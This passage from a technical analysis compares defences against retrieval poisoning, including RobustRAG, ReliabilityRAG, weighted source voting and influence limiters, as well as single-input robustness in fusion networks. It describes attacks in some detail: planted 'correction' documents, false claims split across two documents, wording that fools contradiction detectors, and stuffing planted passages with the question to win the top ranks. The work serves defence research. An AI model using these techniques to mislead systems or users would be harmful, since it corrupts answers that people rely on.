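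RobustRAG's separate groups have the same limits. Ten documents make five groups of two, enough to outvote two spoiled groups, or four groups of up to three, enough to outvote one. Reading documents together reduces how much poisoning the system can tolerate, whichever method combines the results. If a share $p$ of a large collection of retrieved documents is poisoned, about $(1-p)^n$ of the groups of $n$ documents are clean. For most groups to be clean, $p$ must be below 50% for single documents, about 29% for pairs and about 21% for groups of three.

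PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far an attack can turn the averaged vector, but does not directly constrain the answer the model then writes. On Natural Questions with PoisonedRAG passages, the average limit was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) for another small model, Vicuna 7B. Two vectors with nothing in common are 90 degrees apart, so the limit for Vicuna would allow an attacker to replace the meaning of the retrieved text entirely.

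To show that a clean group will be chosen when most groups are clean, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that groups containing a poisoned document lie some distance from the clean ones. They show that PoisonedRAG's passages shift the vectors noticeably. A forged road notice that copies a real one and changes a single number might not shift them enough to notice.

In practice, PRA-RAG did well against existing attacks. With eight documents, one of them poisoned, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Mistral from 46% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 3% on HotpotQA. RobustRAG's rates in the same test were 9% and 24%. But RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack, with 66% to PRA-RAG's 62% on Natural Questions and 56% to 37% on HotpotQA. With Vicuna, PRA-RAG was more accurate on both datasets. A system with a low attack success rate can still give many wrong answers other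 than the ones the attacker wanted.

PRA-RAG also resisted attack when its condition of a clean majority was not met. With 20 documents, four of them poisoned, only 560 of the 1,140 possible groups of three are clean, just under half. At that group size, the attack still succeeded at most 2% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used PoisonedRAG, not an attacker who knows that most groups contain a poisoned document.

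The number of groups grows quickly with $K$. Going through all 560 groups of three from 16 documents took more than a minute per question with Mistral, so Tan and colleagues used a random sample of 200 groups, which took about 12 seconds. Shen, in *ReliabilityRAG*, also samples groups, but accounts for how reliable each document is.

### Partial separation

RAGPart partitions documents at retrieval to try to keep poisoned ones from reaching the model. That would complement RobustRAG, which cannot limit how many bad passages the retriever returns. Xiang and colleagues themselves suggest, as a next step, reducing that number before applying the method.

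SDAG keeps all the documents in one prompt but uses sparse attention to separate them. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier words when it processes each word, and SDAG blocks it between words in different documents. The page with the claim that 18 tonnes is out of date then can't change how the model represents the other nine pages. But the model still draws on all ten pages when it writes the answer, including the claim that the others are out of date. SDAG doesn't count the documents or limit the effect of any one of them, so blocking attention between them doesn't by itself rule out capture.

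### When one document still decides the answer

Zhao and colleagues designed their attack, MONOLOGUE, for an attacker who can add one document and otherwise sees only the answers that any user sees. The document presents the correct answer as the historical record and then reports a later correction. In one example, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has. The planted document gives 23 as the standing count and cites a production record as confirming 24, and the model answers 24.

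The attack's success rates of 82%, 82% and 40% are for a system with no defence, over all 100 questions in each set. Three defences lowered most of these rates. One has the model explain how each document relates to the question, one rewrites the documents before the model reads them, and the third, Astute RAG, compares the documents with what the model already knows. Astute RAG did best, but the attack still succeeded on 30%, 46% and 21% of questions. None of the three has the model answer from each document separately.

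In principle, isolation should work well against this attack. A correction is persuasive because the model reads it alongside the statement it corrects. If the model answers from each document separately, the planted document produces one answer of 24 and can't affect the runs that answer 23. PRA-RAG keeps the documents separate until it has chosen a group, and it limited CorruptRAG, an earlier attack that also presents the correct answer as outdated, to a success rate of at most 6% across six models and three question sets.

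But Zhao and colleagues retrieved only five documents per question, and RobustRAG's default threshold doesn't work with so few. Five answers give $\mu = 0.2 \times 5 = 1$, so a keyword needs to appear in only one answer. "24" would go into the final list beside "23", even if the answers from all four uncompromised documents were 23. A word like "corrected" could also go in, and the model would again see the attacker's framing. The same thing happens with ten retrieved documents if half of them don't address the question.

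This is also a gap in the certificate. The published procedure tries only combinations of keywords that occur in honest answers, but when the threshold is 1, the attacker can add a keyword that occurs in none of them. A sound certificate has to score questions with that threshold as zero.

Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 sets the threshold for five answers at 2, which excludes "24". But Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds lower clean accuracy, because correct keywords are also excluded when answers from uncompromised documents use different words. No setting helps when only two documents produce an answer and one of them is the attacker's, because their disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong.

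Safety therefore depends on how many honest documents contain the answer, and the total number retrieved is a poor measure of it. An attacker can look for questions that few honest documents answer, such as the weight limit of a minor bridge that only the county council and one walking club have written about. Xiang and colleagues don't try to protect questions where useful honest passages don't outnumber malicious ones, arguing that even a person couldn't answer those from the passages alone. An attacker can also outnumber the honest documents on a better-covered question by publishing several pages, since RobustRAG counts documents without checking who wrote them.

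Abstentions do help against a different kind of attack, in which a planted document is meant to make the system refuse to answer. When all the documents share one prompt, one such document can block the answer. RobustRAG would ignore an "I don't know" from that document, as it would any other, and count the remaining answers.

Voting can also reject a true correction. If the council lowers the limit from 18 tonnes to 7.5 this morning, its own page may be the only one of ten that is right, and following the majority would send an 18-tonne lorry over a weakened bridge. A newly dated notice should count for more than nine old pages, but an attacker can fake the date. Xiang and colleagues leave out timestamps and search rankings for that reason. Where facts change quickly, the firm needs a way to verify that a notice came from the council, which counting documents cannot do.

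### Questions that need more than one document

An attacker can also divide a false claim between two documents. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of the 2018 World Cup, which France won. One planted document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other states that the same team won those games and the 2018 World Cup. Neither contains the false answer, but a model that reads both can conclude that Argentina won the World Cup.

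The divided attack gets past filters that inspect documents one at a time and then put those that pass into a shared prompt. On Natural Questions, with a filter that looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention, it succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. Larger models, which tend to reason better, were easier to mislead. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, HODOR, that isolates the documents so that the model can't connect them, and they report that it mitigates the attack effectively.

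It matters, then, whether a defence merely inspects the documents separately or also answers from them separately. In RobustRAG with one document per prompt, the Olympic page gives no answer to a question about the World Cup, and the page linking the two winners gives no name. The model should reply "I don't know" to both. Small groups would offer some protection too. Of the 45 possible pairs of ten documents, only one contains both planted documents, so the false conclusion could arise in only one. (An attacker with two documents could instead put a complete false claim in each and spoil 17 of the 45.)

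But honest documents often need connecting as well. Suppose a driver asks the haulage firm's assistant whether an 18-tonne lorry can take its usual route. One document shows that the route crosses the Mill Lane bridge, and another gives the bridge's weight limit. A model that sees only one of them can't answer. Isolation would block this inference for the same reason it blocks the false conclusion about the World Cup.

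The measured effect of isolating documents on accuracy is less clear than the argument suggests. In tests without an attack, Tan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require several documents. With Vicuna, accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. The need to combine documents may not explain this drop, because accuracy fell further on Natural Questions, from 67% to 48%, where one document is normally enough. With Mistral, accuracy on HotpotQA rose slightly, from 55% to 57%. Perhaps the models already knew one of the two facts they needed, or a single passage gave enough away. Keyword lists may also help, since they can bring facts from different documents together in the final prompt. Few companies could count on any of this with their own records, because a model won't have learned from its training details such as which bridge a particular lorry crosses.

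Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document can answer, and they suggest breaking harder ones into steps. The assistant would first ask which bridge the route crosses and take a vote, then ask for that bridge's weight limit and take another. The documents would still be kept apart, and the program would connect the results. But the attacker needs to win only one of the votes. Ten pages may give the weight limit of the Mill Lane bridge, but probably only the firm's own route sheet shows which lorries cross it. The vote on the route would then have a single source, so anyone who could edit that sheet could choose the bridge.

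## Giving more weight to more reliable sources

Counting documents gives every author equal weight, but the haulage firm may know that some are more reliable than others. Suppose the highway authority's page has been right about bridges 99% of the time, and each of the other four sources 70% of the time. Giving the authority more weight should make the answers more accurate. For yes-or-no questions, an exact rule determines how much more, but following it may allow one source to capture the firm's assistant.

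### The most accurate weights

Let $p_i$ be the chance that source $i$ is right. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that if the sources make their mistakes independently, no rule is more accurate than a weighted vote with

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The rule follows from multiplying odds, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) also describes it as a form of "naive Bayes". Suppose "open" and "shut" are equally likely before any source reports. A report of "open" from source $i$ multiplies the odds that the bridge is open by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a report of "shut" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the assistant can add up the weights on each side. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of 0.

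The authority's weight is $\log 99 = 4.60$. Each of the other four sources has a weight of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, for a total of 3.39. The assistant therefore always gives the authority's answer, and disconnecting the other sources would not change that. The formula is correct to do this if nobody has altered the authority's page. When the authority alone reports "open" and the others all report "shut", the odds are still about 3.3 to 1 that the bridge is open, so siding with the authority is right 77% of the time.

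Capture is less likely when there are more than two possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine the answers of several language models, extends the rule to $K$ answers. If wrong sources are equally likely to give any of the wrong answers, the weight becomes $\log\big((K-1)p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. With four possible weight limits for a bridge, the authority's weight is 5.69 and the others' 1.95 each, so any three of them that agree can outvote it. Independent sources seldom make the same mistake when there are several mistakes to choose from. (If they copy from each other, this advantage disappears.)

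### What it costs to limit the best source

The simplest way to prevent capture is to cap the authority's weight just below 3.39. It then loses whenever all four other sources disagree with it, and wins otherwise. A stricter option is to go back to equal votes.

To compare the rules, we first need the probabilities for the four weaker sources. All four are right with probability $0.7^4 = 0.2401$, and all four are wrong with probability $0.3^4 = 0.0081$. At least three are right with probability 0.6517, and at least two with probability 0.9163.

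With the cap, the answer is right if the authority and at least one other source are right, or if the authority is wrong and the other four are all right:

$$0.99(1-0.0081) + 0.01(0.2401) = 0.984.$$

With equal votes, the authority needs two of the others to be right, and if it is wrong, three of them have to be:

$$0.99(0.9163) + 0.01(0.6517) = 0.914.$$

If an attacker makes the authority's page give the wrong answer every time, the log-odds rule is never right. The capped rule is right only when all four other sources are right, and equal votes are right when at least three of those four are.

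| Rule | Accuracy, all sources honest | Accuracy, authority's page always lies |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 0.990 | 0 |
| Capped weight | 0.984 | 0.240 |
| Equal votes | 0.914 | 0.652 |

Fine-tuning the cap makes no difference here, because any weight for the authority between 1.69 and 3.39 gives the same answers as the capped weight. Any positive weight below 1.69 gives the same answers as equal votes.

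The cap lowers clean accuracy by only about half a percentage point, because the authority disagrees with all four other sources on about one question in a hundred, and it is wrong on some of those. Giving every source an equal vote lowers accuracy by a further seven points, because the other sources then outvote the authority much more often.

Which rule is most accurate on average depends on the chance that the authority's page is compromised. Log-odds weights are best when that chance is below 2.3%, the cap is best between 2.3% and 14.7%, and equal votes are best above 14.7%. The firm would get the same thresholds by including the risk of compromise in $p_i$. At a 2.3% risk, the page's overall accuracy falls from 99% to 96.7%, and the log-odds of 96.7% are 3.39. Capping the page's weight therefore means treating it as at most 96.7% reliable, however good its record.

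These averages make the cap look safer than it is, because an attacker can choose when to lie. An attacker who controls a page could report every bridge correctly except one and keep the page's record of 99%. On that one bridge, the lie would succeed every time under log-odds weights, 76% of the time under the cap and 35% of the time under equal votes. The cap prevents capture in the strict sense, since four honest sources that agree can still overrule the page. But a firm worried about a single expensive mistake has good reason to choose equal votes, even though they do worse on average.

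The firm also has to estimate $p_i$. A source that was right in all 20 checks has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives it an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record reduces the weight to $\log 21 = 3.04$, and a cap on the weight limits the damage if the estimate is still too high.

Weighting sources by their estimated reliability can help a lot when many of them are unreliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates each source's reliability in advance and weights the source's vote accordingly. In the hardest setting of one series of tests, RA-RAG answered 55% of questions correctly, against 19% for RobustRAG and 17% for ordinary RAG. But Shen and colleagues point out that nobody has shown RA-RAG to be robust against attackers.

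### Using search rank without obeying the first result

The order of a search engine's results is a rough measure of their reliability. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented in 2025, uses that order mainly to settle ties. Like RobustRAG, it has the model answer from each document separately and drops the "I don't know" replies. A second, smaller language model then compares every pair of answers and estimates how likely they are to contradict each other.

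The program represents the results as a graph. Each document is a point, and a line joins two documents if the probability that their answers contradict each other exceeds 0.5. The program then finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them (a maximum independent set). If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the best-ranked documents. The model writes the final answer from a single prompt containing the documents in that set.

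Suppose the first, second and fourth pages in a search give the weight limit of the Mill Lane bridge as 18 tonnes, while the third and fifth give it as 44. The program selects the three that agree on 18. If the fourth page didn't mention the bridge, there would be two pages on each side, and the program would choose 18 because the first page gives that figure. When only two pages are relevant and they disagree, the program always chooses the answer from the higher-ranked one. An attacker who holds the top position can therefore still decide the answer to a question that few pages cover.

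Finding the largest set takes milliseconds for up to 20 documents, even though there can be about a million sets to check. Most of the extra time is spent producing the separate answers. With ten documents and Mistral 7B, a typical question took 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary RAG.

#### The guarantee

If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest documents. The honest documents are all consistent with each other, so they form one large set. Any consistent set that contains a malicious document must leave out every honest one, so it is smaller. This amounts to a majority vote, and it also assumes that honest documents never disagree.

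The main theorem allows for mistakes but tolerates less corruption. Let $k$ be the number of documents, of which at most one fifth are corrupted, and let $m$ be the number of honest ones. The detector wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers with probability at most $\epsilon_1$, and misses one between an honest and a malicious answer with probability at most $\epsilon_2$. The theorem requires

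$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for some small constants $\mu$ between 0 and ½ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The chance that a malicious document gets into the selected set then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, once $k$ is large enough.

With 20 documents, four corrupted, and $\mu = 1/4$, the detector can miss up to about a quarter of the real contradictions, but it must raise false alarms on fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs. The detector that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't directly measure false alarms on honest pairs, but they give little reason to expect a rate below 1.6%.

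Results were better in simulations. When 5% of honest pairs were wrongly flagged as contradictory and 20% or 40% of real contradictions were missed, malicious documents rarely got into a largest set until about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20, were corrupted.

The proof also assumes that the detector's mistakes on different pairs are independent, but an attacker benefits from making them coincide. Shen and colleagues tested this with a planted document that leads to the answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is the attacker's choice. The detector rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A", so one wording can cause it to make the same mistake on every honest document. With the planted document at the top of 50 results, the share of questions for which ReliabilityRAG selected it rose from 61% to 72%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the plain "A" when given the documents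 together.

A more serious threat is a document that leads the model to the right answer when read alone and misleads it only when read alongside other documents. ReliabilityRAG would pass such a document into the shared prompt, where nothing limits its influence. RobustRAG does not have this weakness because its final prompt contains only keywords.

#### Results with one or more planted documents

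Shen and colleagues compared ReliabilityRAG with the keyword version of RobustRAG. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, given ten documents, one of which contained an injected instruction. A language model graded the biographies out of 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
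|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The biggest difference is on biographies, where a list of keywords loses too much information. Ordinary RAG scored 81 on them without an attack and 10 when the planted document came last. On the short questions, ReliabilityRAG's lead nearly disappears when the attacker's document is in the top position.

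It was also more robust to several planted documents at the bottom of the list. With Mistral 7B and four of ten documents corrupted, it answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. For that test, Shen and colleagues first replaced the irrelevant documents with rewritten relevant ones.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, got much worse results from their own version of the contradiction filter. They used a small open model to look for contradictions among ten documents per question, up to five of them poisoned. On four document collections, the filter let through 79% to 100% of the poison and removed 19% to 53% of the clean documents. This doesn't refute the theorem, because half is well beyond the one fifth it allows. But five planted passages that all support the same false answer are consistent with each other, and they can easily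 form the largest set if the honest passages disagree or are off topic.

#### Sampling from long lists

Checking every possible set becomes impractical with 50 documents, so ReliabilityRAG draws 20 pairs of documents at random, giving each document 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The model answers from each pair, and the program then looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers.

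The top document has about 10% of the total weight, so about 81% of pairs don't contain it. There is at least a 97.9% chance that at least half of the 20 pairs don't contain it. The 29% limit for groups of two still applies, but to the malicious documents' share of the weight instead of their share of the list.

In practice, the top document did more damage than expected from these numbers. The 61% selection rate is for Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, before the attacker adapted. The rate was likely this high because only 26% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, and, as Shen and colleagues note, the top document can hold a much larger share of the weight once irrelevant documents drop out. The selection rate was 12% for a planted document at rank 25 and 1% at rank 50. The attack success rate was about 22% at rank 1, higher than RobustRAG's, and fell to 1% at rank 50.

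The designer faces the same tradeoff as with the capped vote. Making the weights fall more steeply protects better against attackers far down the list, but it makes the top document more dangerous if an attacker controls it.

### Letting sources earn their influence

Fixed weights don't adjust when a source improves or gets worse. In 2007 Resnick and Sami proposed the influence limiter, which lets a source's influence grow with its demonstrated accuracy. They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like a film or a book. Their 2008 paper, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarizes how it works.

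The system takes the ratings in order and records how much each one changes the prediction. When the person later gives their own rating, the system checks whether each change made the prediction better or worse. A rater earns credit for improvements and loses it for damage. Before the next item, the system limits the rater's influence so that they can do no more harm than their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of false identities the designer wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage the designer will accept.

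A simple version for the bridge works as follows. Let $R$ be a source's credit, including the allowance, and let the assistant's forecast move a fraction $R$ of the way towards the source's report (or all the way if $R$ is above 1). Once a driver has seen the bridge, the assistant adds to the credit

$$\min(R,1) \times (\text{squared error of the old forecast} - \text{squared error of the report}).$$

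Suppose a new source starts with credit $R = 0.01$, the forecast gives a 50% chance that the bridge is open, and the source correctly reports that it is shut. The forecast moves only to 49.5%. The old forecast's squared error was 0.25 and the report's was 0, so the source's credit grows by $0.01 \times 0.25$, a quarter of what it had. After 21 equally useful reports, its credit passes 1 and it can set the forecast by itself. A source that started at 0.001 would need 31. If a source with credit below 1 makes the worst possible report, contradicting a forecast that was certain and correct, its credit drops to zero.

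The harm an identity does can therefore exceed the good it has done by at most $c/n$, so an attacker with $n$ identities can do net damage of at most $c$ over all items. Unlike the voting thresholds, this guarantee holds whatever share of the sources are honest, but it requires somebody to find out the truth afterwards. A driver will eventually reach the bridge, but perhaps nobody will ever check an assistant's answer about an obscure historical date.

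This protection also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers report. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$, so a starting allowance ten times smaller takes only ten more reports in the example. They also proved that any equally robust method must lose information at the same rate in the worst case, because a lucky guesser looks like an expert at first. Therefore, no useful system of this kind can withstand an unlimited number of false identities.

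### Attacks on reputation and ranking

An attacker can behave well at first and use the resulting influence later. The influence limiter allows this on the grounds that the earlier help made up for the harm. But it counts every question as equally important. A source could gain influence through truthful reports about quiet lanes, then use it for one lie that sends a lorry to a closed bridge.

Resnick and Sami deliberately accepted this risk. They contrast their method with a proposal by Wagman and Conitzer, which limits each participant's effect on each vote but can't give good raters more influence over time. The haulage firm could combine the two ideas by letting sources earn influence only up to a cap. It could also keep separate credit for minor and major questions, so that reports about quiet lanes don't increase a source's influence on a decision about a bridge.

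A source can also build a good record with very little effort. In *The Copied Item Injection Attack*, Oostendorp and Sami describe people who copy highly rated posts to build a reputation, a practice they studied on the discussion site Slashdot. Scoring sources on accuracy alone would reward a source for copying the highway authority. The influence limiter gives no credit for repeating what the forecast already contains, though a copier could still get credit if the assistant read its report before the original.

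An attacker who buys or breaks into a trusted source gets the credit it has already earned, without waiting to build it up. Unequal weights also show which source is most worth attacking. The firm can reduce the credit an attacker gains by letting old credit expire and by resetting it when provenance records show a change of owner. Neither measure helps against a break-in that nobody has noticed, so the firm still needs to cap each source's weight.

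Kumar and Sahaym include such a cap in their own filter, which estimates the odds that a document is malicious. A source's good record can divide those odds by at most 4, while a bad record can multiply them by up to 20. If the text alone suggests odds of 9 to 1 that a document is malicious, even the most trusted source can lower them only to 9 to 4. This limits what an attacker can gain from a purchased reputation. Their experiments do not show that the trust scores work, because the source's identity always revealed which documents were malicious.

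Weighting documents by a source label can work only if the label is accurate. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed number for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a small test with ten medical questions, the share of malicious documents in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and on two questions it rose. The malicious documents in that test were labeled accurately, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who could add a false label would avoid the penalty. The obvious defense is for the system to assign the label from an authenticated identity and never read it from the document.

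Shen and colleagues say search rank is harder to fake because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Their experiments don't test that claim, because they placed the malicious document at a rank they chose. They had also reordered Google's results with a model that judges how relevant a text is to the question, and an attacker can write a text to be relevant.

Kumar and Sahaym's results show how easily an attacker can push planted passages to the top of a ranking that depends only on similarity to the question. The published code for the PoisonedRAG attack begins each planted passage with the question itself. When Kumar and Sahaym ranked five such passages with five clean ones for each of 100 questions, the planted passages took all five top places for 86 questions. Without the repeated question, they did so for only 14. A ranking should therefore rely on evidence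 that a page's author can't write. Shen and colleagues mention one older method that starts from a small set of pages that people have checked and passes trust along the links between pages.

Even an unmanipulated ranking can mislead if strangers can write on a highly ranked page. In the restaurant attack by Zhang and colleagues, the planted sentence appeared in a Reddit thread that the search had already returned, so the attacker did not need to improve the thread's rank. An assistant that weights the whole thread by Reddit's reputation gives that weight to anyone who posts a comment. To avoid this, it would have to treat each commenter as a separate source, with no more influence than a new account has earned.

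## Training a model not to depend on one input

A designer can read the voting and weighting rules described so far and cap a source's weight by changing a number. This is harder when several inputs go straight into one neural network, because training determines how much the network relies on each input. For example, a robot's network might take in images from three cameras, the electric current in each motor and a written instruction, and nobody chooses how much the cameras count. Dependency regularization therefore has to change the training to limit how much the network relies on any one input.

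Most research on training a model not to depend on one input concerns sensors and recordings. Researchers call each type of input, such as images, sound or text, a modality. A modality is a separate source only if an attacker could control it without controlling the others.

### Why ordinary training leans on one input

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, set out a small linear model that is older than today's agents but still shows the problem clearly. Two sources each carry some information of their own, and both carry a third piece. Suppose the automated greenhouse also controls its own watering. A station on the roof measures outdoor temperature $t$ and sunlight $s$, a unit indoors measures soil dryness $d$ and sunlight, and the water the plants need is

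$$y = t + 2d + 3s.$$

The controller learns to predict $y$ from past records. Only one instrument measures temperature and only one measures dryness, so those weights have to be 1 and 2. But the controller can take sunlight from either instrument. Its prediction is

$$\hat y = (t + g_1 s) + (2d + g_2 s),$$

where the first bracket comes from the roof station and the second from the indoor unit. This is exactly right whenever $g_1 + g_2 = 3$. If both instruments always worked in the past, the records give no reason to prefer one split to another.

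The split then depends on how training adjusts the weights. Training usually starts with small weights and keeps adjusting them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose the indoor unit reports sunlight in numbers three times as large as the roof station's. Its weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of weight moves the prediction three times as far, so its contribution grows nine times as fast. Training stops when there is no error left to correct. By then, if temperature, dryness and sunlight vary independently, the indoor unit supplies 2.7 of the 3 and the roof station only 0.3.

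Real inputs differ in noise, detail and timing as well as scale. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a "Greedy Learner Hypothesis" that networks favour whichever input reduces the error fastest. It also cites a theoretical result that learning from one input early in training can leave a lasting bias, which rebalancing the size of the adjustments cannot fully correct. Earlier theory is consistent with this. *Modality Competition* (2022) explains why a network trained on several inputs together can do worse than the best network trained on one. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves, in a simplified setting, that joint training can reach zero error after learning fewer features from each input than separate training would.

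### Splitting the shared weight

Suppose one of the two instruments becomes noisy. Each of its readings picks up a random error with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the other errors. The expected squared error in the prediction is then the sum of the squared weights on that instrument's readings:

$$E_1 = 1^2 + g_1^2 \quad\text{(roof)}, \qquad E_2 = 2^2 + g_2^2 \quad\text{(indoors)}.$$

| Sunlight weight, roof | Sunlight weight, indoors | Error if the roof station is noisy | Error if the indoor unit is noisy | Worst case |
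|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Moving sunlight weight to the roof raises $E_1$ and lowers $E_2$, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

$$1 + g_1^2 = 4 + (3-g_1)^2 \;\Rightarrow\; 6g_1 = 12 \;\Rightarrow\; g_1 = 2.$$

The roof station should carry more of the sunlight weight because the indoor unit already has the larger weight of its own. If the two private weights are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and the shared weight is $\beta_3$, the best split is

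$$g_1 = \frac{\beta_3}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2}{\beta_3^2}\right),$$

unless the private weights are so unequal that $|\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2| \ge \beta_3^2$. The source with the smaller private weight should then carry all of the shared weight.

The obvious precaution is to add noise to every input during training, but this gives the wrong split. It minimizes $E_1 + E_2$, which is 9.5 for equal weights and 10 for the split of 2 and 1. The controller would choose equal weights, and its worst single-source error would be 6.25. Kim and Ghosh instead minimize what they call the maximum single-source noise loss,

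$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxSSN}} = \max_i\, \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f(x_i + \epsilon_i,\, x_{-i})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error and $\epsilon_i$ is noise in source $i$ alone. Their training algorithm alternates between clean and noisy steps. On a noisy step it corrupts each source in turn, measures the error each time, and adjusts the network only on the worst case. The clean steps are there to preserve accuracy when nothing is wrong.

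One test used AVOD, a network that finds cars in street scenes from a camera image and laser-scanner readings. On easy scenes, adding noise to whichever input did more damage cut the network's average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 76.4 to 47.4. After single-source training, the noisy score was 71.7 and the clean score was 76.3. Training with noise in both inputs at once gave a noisy score of only 61.5. On moderately difficult scenes, however, single-source training lowered the clean score from 72.7 to 67.1.

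Kim and Ghosh also consider an attacker who can shift every reading from one source by up to $\varepsilon$. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to turn the water on, the attacker can move the controller's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of that source's weights. In the greenhouse these sums are $1+g_1$ and $2+g_2$, and the best split is again 2 and 1. An attacker who shifts both sources at once can move the score by $6\varepsilon$, however the controller divides the sunlight weight. Training against this second attacker therefore doesn't favor any split. It can arrive at the best one, as Kim and Ghosh point out, but it could equally end with 0 and 3.

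None of this prevents capture, because the prediction is still a weighted sum, and Blanchard and colleagues showed that any one source can dictate the result of such a sum. Spreading the weights makes a small error less harmful, but resisting a large one requires a rule that doesn't simply add up whatever the sources report.

### Excluding the input that disagrees

The odd-one-out network avoids depending on any one input by comparing the inputs before it combines them. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for systems with three inputs. This work is also dated, since the networks were small and none was a language-model agent, but the attacks were much harder to withstand than random noise.

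A separate network first turns each input into a list of numbers, $z_i$. The odd-one-out network reads all three lists and gives four probabilities: one for each input being the inconsistent one, and one for all three being consistent. The system also has four ways of combining the lists. One uses all three, and each of the others leaves out a different input. The final combination is their average, weighted by the probabilities:

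$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} o_i\, e_{-i}(z) + o_4\, e_{\text{all}}(z).$$

Here $o_i$ is the probability that input $i$ is the odd one out, and $e_{-i}$ is the combination that excludes it. If the network assigns a 90% probability to somebody having altered the camera image, the combination that excludes the camera gets 90% of the weight.

For every training example, the program looks for the small change to each input that does the most damage to the current system. It then trains the odd-one-out network to identify the changed input and the combining step to answer correctly despite the change. The networks that read the individual inputs are not retrained, so the driving system needed training for only about 3.3% of its parameters.

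The tests were white-box: the attacker knew everything about the system, including the defence. The attacker could change one input within a fixed limit. For example, it could change each value in an image by at most 8 or 16 parts in 256, or change one word per sentence of text. The tasks were recognizing actions in kitchen videos, finding objects in street scenes and judging whether film reviewers were positive or negative. For each task, the table shows the attack that left the odd-one-out system with its lowest score. The car detection score is average precision, and the other scores are percentages correct.

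| Task and attacked input | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Kim and Ghosh's method, attacked | Odd-one-out, no attack | Odd-one-out, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, images | 30.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 31.4 | 16.8 |
| Cars, camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 90.6 | 85.1 |
| Film reviews, text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 | 82.0 | 66.1 |

The ordinary network failed almost completely on kitchen actions even though two of its three inputs were untouched. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks did no better, as one would expect from a mean. The column for Kim and Ghosh shows an adaptation of their method, which helped on two tasks but fell well short of its results against random noise. The odd-one-out system beat the better of two earlier robust methods by 7.8 to 25.2 percentage points on kitchen videos, 19.7 to 48.2 on object detection and 1.6 to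 6.7 on film reviews.

The method works better when the inputs overlap more. In the street scenes, where the three inputs were a camera image and two depth maps of the same view, the network identified the altered input at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos, the rates were 73% for images, 89% for motion and 85% for sound. The sound of a tap gives little information about what a hand is doing, so a false image may not conflict with the other inputs. The network also labelled only 67% of unaltered kitchen clips as consistent, though these false alarms did not lower accuracy on those clips.

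The defence has no formal guarantee of robustness. An attacker who can make the altered input look consistent gets it into the combination, and the attack in these tests searched for such an input for only ten steps. Even when the model correctly detects the altered input, it leaves some weight on combinations that include it. If the model assigns 90% probability to the correct detection, the remaining 10% may be harmless when the attacker can make only small changes, but the formula doesn't limit what an arbitrary input could contribute.

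### Dropping the dominant input

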